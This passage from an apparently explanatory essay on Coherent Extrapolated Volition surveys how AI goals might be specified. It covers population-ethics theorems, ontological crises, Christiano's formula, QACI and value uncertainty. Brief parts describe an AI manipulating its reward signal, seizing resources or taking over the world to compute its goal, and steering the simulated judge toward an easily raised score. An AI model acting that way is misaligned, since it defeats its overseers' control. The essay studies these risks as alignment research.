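The AI could use an incomplete ranking instead. Under the *overtaking* rule, one future is better than another if, from some point on, its running total stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. This ranks a future of all 1s above a future of all 0.5s. It leaves 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … unranked, because the first future's running total alternates between being 1 ahead and being equal. An AI that follows the agreement reading can accept such gaps.

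Extrapolated people might also reject the demands. They might give distant generations less weight, or decide that physics makes an infinite future impossible. Even if they accepted both demands, the AI would need to compare only the futures it could bring about, whereas the theorems cover every conceivable infinite future. In his June 2004 message, Yudkowsky gives the choice between a theory with infinite utilities and one without them as an example of what the AI should leave to extrapolated humankind. Leaving the choice to extrapolated people is reasonable if their decisions agree.

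### Conflicting demands about population

An AI that influences how many people will ever live faces a conflict even in a finite future. Eckersley presents several theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed that plausible conditions on a ranking of populations contradict each other. The simplest theorem includes the condition that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose this is true of P, a population of 1,000 people who each have a welfare of 100. Three further conditions lead from P to other populations.

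| Population | Who lives in it | Comparison with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people at 100 | |
| Q | The same 1,000 at 101, and a vast number of others at 1 | At least as good: the first group gains, and the others have lives worth living |
| R | As many people as in Q, all at 2 | At least as good: equality and the gain to the many make up for the loss to the few |
| S | As many people as in R, all at 3 | Better: everyone gains |

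So S is better than P. But everyone in S has a life barely worth living, so P must be at least as good as S. No complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have utility functions. He thinks learning values from people doesn't avoid the problem, because people hold these conflicting intuitions and a system that learns a complete ranking from them must still violate at least one. He also rejects attempts to trade off the competing aims. For example, any weighting that lets the value of total welfare grow without limit eventually favours a population like S over one like P.

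Eckersley's remedy is a partial order, and he proves that it must leave at least two steps of the circle unranked. If an AI left only P and S unranked, the other three comparisons would imply that S is better than P, so the AI would have ranked them after all. Eckersley also considers an AI that is uncertain which complete ranking is right. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four steps, so the steps' chances of being broken add up to at least 100%, and at least one step must have a 25% chance or more of being wrong.

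The theorem is a strong objection to a utility function that must respect all four intuitions, but it doesn't show that every utility function is ill-defined. Total welfare, for example, is well defined: P scores 100,000, and S scores more if it has over 33,333 people. Someone who maximises total welfare accepts that S can be better than P, as some philosophers do.

Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible for programmers to give up one of the demands while people are so uncertain and divided. But CEV leaves that decision to extrapolated people, who might find a good reason to reject one of them. If they all rejected the same one, the contradiction would disappear. If they were divided, each group would have its own admissible ranking, and the AI could act only where those rankings agreed. It could still prefer everyone in P having a welfare of 101 to everyone having 100.

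A superintelligence would eventually have to deal with the disputed cases. For example, it might have to choose whether to settle a galaxy with a small, very happy population or a vast, barely contented one. Under the agreement reading, it could leave that choice to people, as long as it kept both possibilities open. An AI that has to maximise would need to determine which outcome is better.

### When the AI's picture of the world changes

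A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes described in terms of an ontology, the AI's model of what the world contains. The AI may discover that this model is wrong, which Peter de Blanc (2011) calls an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an AI that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the AI adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it can no longer use the old definition to score the states of the new model.

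An AI could avoid this by valuing only its own inputs, such as a reward signal, since those stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the programmers care about the world, and a signal is only a stand-in that the AI might manipulate. He proposes translating the goal instead. If U scores the old model's states and φ maps each new state to an old one, then a new state x gets the score U(φ(x)). If φ maps x to several old states with different probabilities, the AI averages their scores, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc chooses φ so that, after translation, the two models' predictions about the effects of actions and the AI's observations match as closely as possible.

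He tests this on an AI that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The AI then discovers that there are five places. His program matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It matches the new middle place to the old second and third with a probability of about a half each. The right-hand end keeps its value of 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would expect.

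A slightly different goal makes the translation less obvious. Suppose the four places were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. De Blanc's matching makes the five places worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, but it would be just as reasonable to space the values evenly, at 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. Now suppose an AI can either have the second place for certain or take a gamble with a 30% chance of the right-hand end and a 70% chance of the left-hand end. The gamble is worth 0.9 under both translations, so the AI would choose the second place under the first translation and the gamble under the second. The old goal does not determine which translation is right. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it works only for small models with finitely many states.

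The problem is serious for CEV because people describe what they want in terms of friends, homes and promises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that everything humans value exists only in high-level models of the world, and not among atoms and quarks. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests that programmers could describe the objects they care about, and the AI could look for matches in whatever model it learns. This works if exactly one kind of thing matches. A description of a person written for biological humans might only partly match a computer copy of someone, and the AI would have to decide whether the copy counts as a person.

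People's understanding of the world also changes, and they often keep their wants when it does. People who learn that tables are mostly empty space still want tables. But a want can also split into several. Someone who enjoys "heat" in food may learn that the heat of soup and the heat of chilli are different things, and could go on to value temperature, spiciness, both or neither. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values in such cases, since an AI that serves human values may need to do the same.

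CEV has an advantage here, because the better-informed versions of people reinterpret their own wants. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper contains an example, though he uses it for a different purpose. Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone. He later learns that there are no such beings, but his wish to be free of hatred grows stronger. The better-informed Fred can say which part of his wish mattered. If he had cared as much about living for ever as about not hating, he would have had to choose what his old wish meant once he learned the truth, and different versions of him could have chosen differently.

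## Attempts to write the goal down, or to point to it without a definition

Many of the difficulties so far come from phrases such as "knew more", which people can interpret differently. A mathematical formula leaves less room for interpretation, so several researchers have tried to write a goal like CEV as mathematics. Their approach is a kind of *indirect normativity*, which the EA Forum's topic page of that name describes as specifying an AI's values through something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of stating the values directly.

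### Christiano's formula

In the best-known attempt, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a goal by what one person would decide after thinking for a very long time with a very powerful computer. The definition has three parts.

1. *H* is the person. Researchers record a great deal of data about one brain, say Fred's. H is the mathematical model that a specified search picks out as the explanation of the recordings.
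2. *T* is the computer Fred has to work with. It is an idealised machine with unlimited memory, and a mathematician can define it as exactly as any other Turing machine.
3. *U* is the result. Connect H to T, let Fred think and run programs for as long as he needs, and take the number between 0 and 1 that he finally gives. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

Telling an AI to raise a number can guide what it does even though a fixed calculation determines the number. Fred can use his computer to simulate worlds like ours, including the AI and its actions. He could decide to return 0.9 if the simulated AI helps people flourish and 0.1 if it doesn't. An AI that understood this would have a reason to help people flourish, so Fred in effect chooses its utility function.

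H and T appear only in the definition, so nobody has to build them. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a summary of the proposal on LessWrong, Christiano expects that someone in Fred's position would start by making pleasant surroundings for himself. He might then create colleagues, either by copying himself or by simulating a world like Earth. People with as much time as they want would do the philosophical work that programmers have no time for.

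Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI. In *Formalizing value extrapolation* he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that precision at least makes the objections easier to state.

### A definite number that nobody can compute

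A blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), compares U with the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number is easy to define, but no computer could count the primes one by one. Someone could still bet sensibly on its size, which a well-known theorem gives to within a tiny fraction of a per cent, but not on its last digit, since nobody knows whether the number is odd or even.

An AI could treat U in the same way. Suppose it is 95% confident that Fred would give plan A a score of 0.8, and thinks he would otherwise give it 0.1. The plan's expected score is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765, so the AI can choose it over a plan that would certainly get 0.5 without computing U. Christiano hoped that an AI able to follow any reasoning people can follow would avoid whatever people suspect would score low under U, such as torture.

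One commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* doubted that the AI could follow that reasoning, and gave an example using a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from some data, from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. Suppose the definition of H contains only the hash of Fred's brain recordings, with an instruction to search all possible recordings for the one that matches. If only one matches, H and U are the same as before. People who know where the hash came from can still say that U probably counts torture as bad, but an AI that can't reverse the hash can't reach that conclusion from the formula.

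Two definitions can specify the same function even when only one of them gives an AI any guidance. Someone in the discussion replied that the AI could use the models people use to predict one another, or ask people directly. The critic answered that the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and that nobody could formalise "torture" for it to ask about. The AI might not start with enough computing power to interpret even the original recordings.

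Another commenter warned that the AI might also "eat the universe" to get more computing power for calculating U accurately, and that it could do this before it knew what Fred cared about. A third thought that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world for Fred's purposes could also see that it should do so without destroying anything. That is plausible for an AI that already understands most of U, but the danger is that the AI will act before it understands that much.

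Christiano later accepted that an AI could become powerful without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried that the people in the definition might reach bad conclusions because their circumstances would be so strange. In a newer version he therefore defines utility through people who live in the real world under their AI's protection and pass the decision on to their own later selves. The AI has to answer questions about how such people would judge their future, which should be easier than questions about an unlimited computer. But people who come to regret something in their past may not want to report it if the AI would then bring about a different future in which they never existed. He thought it was unclear how to deal with this.

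### Deliberation that never ends

Fred may also never give a number. He could wait for a program that never finishes, or keep putting off the decision. One commenter imagined someone with an unlimited computer innocently creating an attractive companion first, and never getting round to moral philosophy.

A mathematician can give U a value in these cases by adding that U is 0 if Fred never answers. The formula then always has exactly one value, although no method can always tell whether Fred will answer, as Turing proved for programs in general. This uncertainty need not affect what the AI does. If there is a 30% chance that Fred never answers, the plan that is best in the other 70% is still best overall, because every plan scores 0 when he never answers.

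The default fills a gap in the formula, but people would rather have Fred's answer. Christiano suggests a safeguard that returns control to Fred if one of his programs runs for more than, say, a million years. However, he wants Fred to be able to run programs of any length eventually, so no fixed limit is right for all of them. A commenter proposed giving T an extra instruction that reports whether a program will ever stop. A mathematical definition can include such an instruction even though no real computer could have one, but it would make U harder for the AI to reason about.

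A limit on Fred's whole deliberation goes further, because it makes U computable in principle, but the length of the limit can also determine the answer. Suppose Fred changes his mind every thousand years about whether people should settle other galaxies. Limits of 100,000 and 101,000 years then give opposite goals. If his views instead stop changing after 50,000 years, every longer limit gives the same goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* says that a simulated person's morality may settle in the long run, but that this may depend on other details, such as whether his surroundings put him through periodic stress.

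The same post objects that modelling decisions that look technical are actually moral. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so perhaps the simulated Fred should never be hungry. But the capacity to go hungry may also be part of why people sympathise with each other. The programmers could instead let Fred feel hunger but prevent him from making decisions until he has eaten. This third option might lead to a third morality over hundreds of years.

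### Whether the person in the formula is a good judge

One commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* thought Fred's task was far too hard for one person, since he would have to organise a society of simulated people and keep his own values and theirs from drifting. Another thought that someone shut away to answer moral questions might give wrong answers out of spite. Christiano replies that Fred is not a prisoner, since he controls his surroundings. But he also raises the problem that Fred would soon realise he was in a hypothetical situation. Christiano expects that making this discovery himself would change his views about whether hypothetical people matter.

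That change could have serious consequences, because if human values are partly selfish, the people in the calculation might tell the AI to benefit them instead of the biological humans outside. CEV has a version of this problem, because "myself" in "what I want for myself" refers to a different person when an idealised copy says it. An idealised Fred avoids the problem if he acts as an adviser with the actual Fred in mind, but nothing in H and T gives him that role.

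Another objection is that the AI might influence Fred. Because he can simulate the AI, its choices could affect his decision, perhaps leading him to return a number that is easy to raise. One reply is that Fred should take no input from the AI and should not run it inside the calculation until he understands how to do so safely. He would need the same precaution against any other dangerous program, though he has to recognise the danger before he starts.

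Searching through simulated futures is risky even without a hostile AI. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* calls possible futures *siren worlds* if they are terrible but pass every test people have set for a good one. Someone who searched all possible futures for the most appealing would eventually find some of these, and the essay argues that they would be fooled if they inspected them. They would be safer considering a few futures they had reason to trust than picking the best-looking one from an enormous number.

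These objections concern whether U would be a good goal, and U would have a definite value even if they were all right. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* bears more directly on definition, because it argues that Christiano has formalised handing value extrapolation over to simulated humans without explaining the extrapolation itself. The essay favours identifying the human decision procedure, idealising it by its own criteria and giving the AI the resulting utility function. That would be closer to CEV, but someone would have to say exactly what "by its own criteria" means, which is the part Christiano leaves to Fred.

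### Finding a question instead of a brain

Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, of the research organisation Orthogonal, developed the *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI), a formula that does not need a model of anyone's brain. Suppose Fred receives a computer file containing a question on Monday and saves his answer on Friday. QACI is about what he would have saved if the file had contained a different question.

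This is easy to say in English but hard to write as a formula, which has to pick out Fred's files from all the matter in the universe. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* does it roughly as follows.

1. Consider every universe that a quantum computer could in principle simulate, and give more weight to those with simpler starting states.
2. Look in these universes for Monday's file and for two very large files of background information, which might contain the AI's code and a copy of Wikipedia. To find a file, look for a pair of programs. One splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts them back together. Simpler and faster programs count for more.
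3. Use the second program to put a new question of the same length in place of the old one. Give more weight to altered worlds that share more of their past with the original.
4. Follow the altered world forward and find Fred's answer, which carries a long digital signature so that the formula can recognise it.
5. Let the new question be something like "return a good scoring of actions", and read the answer as a piece of mathematics. The answer may put further questions to further versions of Fred. It should end in a function that scores each action open to the AI.
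6. Combine the scores from all the likely universes and locations. The AI then looks for an action with a high combined score.

Fred can therefore deliberate for far longer than a week by passing his notes from one counterfactual week to the next. An AI can act on guesses about the result, as it can with Christiano's U.

Leake and Persson believe they have filled in most of the critical details, but several choices remain. They ask for "some" measure of simplicity with certain properties, which many measures have. They would combine the scores by averaging, or perhaps by a bargaining rule that makes it harder for one scoring function to threaten another. The signature must be easy for people to produce but impossible for the AI to work out, and they have only suggestions for how to guarantee this. Their mathematics is a template that gives a different formula for each set of choices.

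The search for the file is another weak point. An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, concedes that the function for extracting a file from one world would return "garbage" in the great majority of other worlds. The hope is that the correct cases still stand out from the noise. If they didn't, the formula would still give the AI a well-defined goal, but one based on garbage.

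Orthogonal's researchers present QACI as a way to carry out CEV, and *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* has a heading for posts on that subject. But nothing in the formula makes anyone wiser. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* says that if the people answering the questions wanted as many diamonds as possible, QACI would give the AI that goal. Fred has to decide for himself to learn more, consult others and think about what humanity wants.

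### Writing down the extrapolation itself

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is closer to what *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* called for. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level model of the world and of the adult brains in it. Her procedure looks for the decision algorithm a brain is running. The algorithm must match the brain's causal structure, compress its behaviour well, and make the person seem as reasonable as possible, a standard philosophers call *charity*. The procedure then identifies the considerations the person uses in deciding what to value, and works out what follows from them.

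Charity rules out the mirror-image Fred, but it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Ku states that assumption precisely enough for a program to use. Someone who weighed charity against compression differently could attribute different values to the same brain.

A participant in *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* preferred Christiano's formula because it assumes less about what morality is. The participant also suggested that people's deepest norms may determine only a small part of their moral views, with their surroundings and the competition for status determining the rest. If so, Ku's procedure might identify the norms correctly but still require someone to specify which surroundings to assume.

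| Formula | What it looks for | Who does the idealising | What the AI receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A model of one brain that explains recordings of it | The person, with an unlimited computer | A single number to raise |
| QACI | Particular files on a computer | The people who answer a chain of questions | A score for every action |
| MetaEthical.AI | The decision algorithm in each brain | A formal procedure, using each person's own standards for what to value | A goal that follows from those standards |

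These attempts refute the broadest form of the strong objection. People can state a goal that depends on idealised human judgement, and that statement can denote a single function even though nobody can compute it. Christiano's formula with a default of 0 passes the tests of existence and uniqueness almost automatically, as any well-specified calculation does. Stability is more doubtful because Fred has to build his surroundings from nothing, and a commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* pointed out that his first decisions could affect all the later ones chaotically. The commenter added that the result might still be good enough.

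But a definite formula doesn't necessarily define CEV. Suppose programmers using Christiano's method can choose Fred's brain or Ann's, have the person start alone or in company, and end the process after a thousand years or a million. These choices give eight formulas, each with exactly one value. The 2004 definition favours company, but it doesn't mention Fred, Ann or a number of years. Fred could try to work out what all of humanity would want and return that, but his answer would then depend on how he interpreted CEV.

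The eight formulas might all give the same result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* says it is possible that every starting point eventually leads to the right utility function, but too uncertain to stake the future on. Nobody can run the calculations to check, and none of the proposals includes a proof that the others would reach the same result.

### Telling an AI what people mean

Perhaps nobody needs a formula for CEV to point to it. People pointed to water and talked about it long before anyone knew its chemical composition. An AI that understood people well might similarly know what they meant by CEV, even if none of them could define it.

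Yudkowsky's plan to explain CEV to an AI that has learned what people mean relies on this. The AI would "do what I know I mean", following the intention behind an instruction instead of its literal wording, and would fill in the details of CEV from its programmers' understanding of the idea. A forum contributor described a similar plan as two layers of indirection, in which programmers build an AI that does what they tell it, then tell it in English to find out what people value.

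The researcher Alex Flint objects that this assumes the details are already in the programmers' minds. If the programmers have no clear idea of what it means to extrapolate someone, an AI that examines their thinking won't find one. Flint argues that CEV lacks a theory of what becomes wiser, and uses four thought experiments to show where it needs one.

- A robot vacuum cleaner has an explicit goal and a map of the house. Give it a map of the whole Earth and a better planning program, and it will clean more floors, but it will never question whether clean floors matter. People sometimes do revise their goals in that way, and CEV has no account of what they have that the robot lacks.
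- An AI could extrapolate a person and then act on what they would dream about. That sounds absurd, while acting on what they would want sounds sensible. But both are psychological states, and Flint wants a principle that explains why one is a guide to goodness and the other is not.
- A simple table of which word follows which in someone's tweets is clearly too crude a model to extrapolate. A complete copy of their brain presumably isn't. Programmers need to know how much detail is enough, and whether a language model has it.
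- Researchers who believed in astrology might build a simulated world in which the planets govern people's lives. Someone who lived there for thousands of years would learn a great deal about astrology. Modern researchers could make the same kind of mistake with an assumption so deep that they don't notice making it.

Flint thinks that each attempt to use wisdom from the future depends on some choice that people must make without that wisdom. They also can't check the result against their own opinions, because real wisdom might look as strange to them as nonsense would. They would need a theory to know that they had built the right thing.

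A commenter defended adding layers of indirection because people are very likely to go wrong if they write down what is good, somewhat less likely if they write down how to learn it, and perhaps less likely still if they tell the AI when it has learned this correctly. This feedback can supply some of the assumptions that behaviour alone can't. The commenter also preferred a fair process to a direct definition because imposing one's own idea of goodness is a way of taking over the world.

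Flint's argument is strong against the claim that an AI could find one complete definition of CEV in its programmers' minds, but weaker against the claim that it could find anything useful there. The programmers know that they don't mean dreams, word tables or potted plants, and an AI that understood this could reject a vast number of formulas. The remaining formulas would be ones its programmers had no opinion about. To pick one of these, the AI would have to do more than find out what its programmers meant.

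### Formulas as stand-ins

Another argument in the forum debates is that any formula is only a stand-in for CEV, to use until someone finds a better one. People can already describe ways indirect normativity might go wrong. Fred might fall for a siren world, or social pressure might twist his simulated community. Since people would call those results mistakes, the formula can't be what they mean by human values.

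One reply was that the people simulated in the formula can look for such failures too. They can experiment on one part of their community while watching from another, and they can guard against any problem that someone outside can foresee. The critic accepted this only in part, because the simulated people might never think of the problem, or might think of it after they had changed too much to care. Including many more people would help the group notice mistakes but make its social life harder to keep healthy. The critic therefore wanted as many people as possible to look for flaws before anyone ran the system.

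Treating formulas as stand-ins for CEV explains how people can criticise and improve them, and it fits Yudkowsky's wish for a dynamic that can rewrite itself. But if two improved formulas conflict, calling both of them stand-ins doesn't help us choose between them, just as calling CEV a method of discovery didn't help us choose between the rival parliaments.

### An AI that is unsure of its goal

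Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016 that an AI should start out uncertain about its objective. In their model, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. The machine has to learn it from what the person does, so programmers don't have to write it down.

Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to consult people. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 60% chance that a plan is worth 10 to Fred and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Fred knows which it is and answers honestly, asking him has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the AI will go ahead only if the plan is good.

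Großmann notes that this approach avoids fixing the target in advance, but that behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people want. The mirror-image Fred is an extreme case. If the AI starts with equal confidence in a reward R and its opposite, −R, and nothing Fred does can favour either, then every plan has an expected reward of 0.5R − 0.5R = 0, and the AI is indifferent between them. It needs some starting assumption about people before its uncertainty is useful.

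Now suppose the plan is worth 10 on one acceptable interpretation of what Fred wants and −20 on another, and no fact makes either correct. The AI can still assign them 60% and 40%, but these are weights that someone chose, not the chances that each interpretation is correct. More data can't make the weights more accurate, because there is no correct interpretation to find. Asking Fred also loses the value it had in the calculation, because the AI can't learn from his answer which interpretation is right. He may say yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, depending on how the AI phrases the question.

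The word "jade" illustrates the difference. People used it for centuries before chemists found that it covered two minerals. The chemists could tell a jeweller what jade was made of, but they could not discover which mineral was the real jade, so jewellers could only decide how to use the word from then on.

If Fred has no settled view about the plan, the AI could also let him form one and let his decision settle the matter. This is sensible, and it resembles Yudkowsky's wish to keep options open. But the AI would then be following a rule that Fred's decisions count, rather than gathering evidence about a want he already had, and someone would have to add conditions about how he makes those decisions.

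An uncertain AI may still behave well when the answer is indeterminate. It will avoid anything that is bad on every construal, so it has as much reason as before to prevent the paperclips. It may be less careful where the construals disagree. If the weights in the example were 70% and 30%, the plan would have an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, and the AI would go ahead even though the plan is very bad for Fred on an equally legitimate construal. A rule that ranks plans only where all the construals agree would not allow this. Uncertainty about the goal is therefore useful when the AI doesn't know the answer, but programmers who suspect that the answer is indeterminate need a different rule for combining the candidates.

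### Giving up a single target

Others would stop looking for one goal that represents everybody. According to the theory of appropriateness described earlier, a person's preferences depend on the setting, so there may be no more general preferences to extrapolate. Joel Leibo and colleagues, who developed the theory, also doubt that rational people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough, and they treat lasting disagreement as normal. In their view, an AI should follow the norms that fit the place and community it is working in, those norms should be open to change, and no single authority should set all of them.

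This suits many ordinary tasks. An AI that helps in a hospital and an AI that writes comedy should behave differently, and nobody has to decide which is closer to humanity's volition. This approach is harder to apply to a decision that affects every community at once, such as whether to settle another galaxy. Someone must also decide what counts as a community and what its members may do to each other. If CEV is read as an initial dynamic, it could lead to the same arrangement, because extrapolated people might choose a patchwork of local rules.

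Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, and separates three problems in specifying what an AI should be aligned with. The *normative* problem is to decide what the target should be. The *epistemic* problem is to find out what people want and what the AI's actions will do. The *dynamic* problem is that the target moves, and it includes his "performative target shift".

He also warns against judging an AI by results alone. If an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2000, the invention might have matched everything its users intended. If transformers later did great harm, people could then call the invention misaligned. Großmann compares this to hindsight in negligence cases, where courts are supposed to ask what someone could have known at the time. He concludes that people must set the target beforehand, because otherwise they can describe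 almost any bad outcome as unintended.

CEV could be fixed as a target beforehand, at least if its definition were complete, and it is supposed to include consequences that people today can't foresee. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. Unknown to anyone, a dangerous germ relies on a similar kind of binding, so the same work could help someone make a weapon. People who "knew more" would take that into account. Our ignorance of such facts is part of the epistemic problem and doesn't make the target ill-defined, just as lost evidence doesn't make the number of Caesar's hairs ill-defined. The normative problem is more serious for CEV, because people who knew more might still not know whose wishes to count or how to combine them.

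Großmann partly accepts two replies to his argument. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling agree that people's values differ, and would align AI with principles that come from a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but thinks it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process. Yudkowsky's initial dynamic has the same difficulty. Dai and Xiao reply that people can manage conflicting objectives together without resolving the conflict. Großmann agrees that people can build useful systems despite inconsistent aims, though they must keep making moral choices as they use them.
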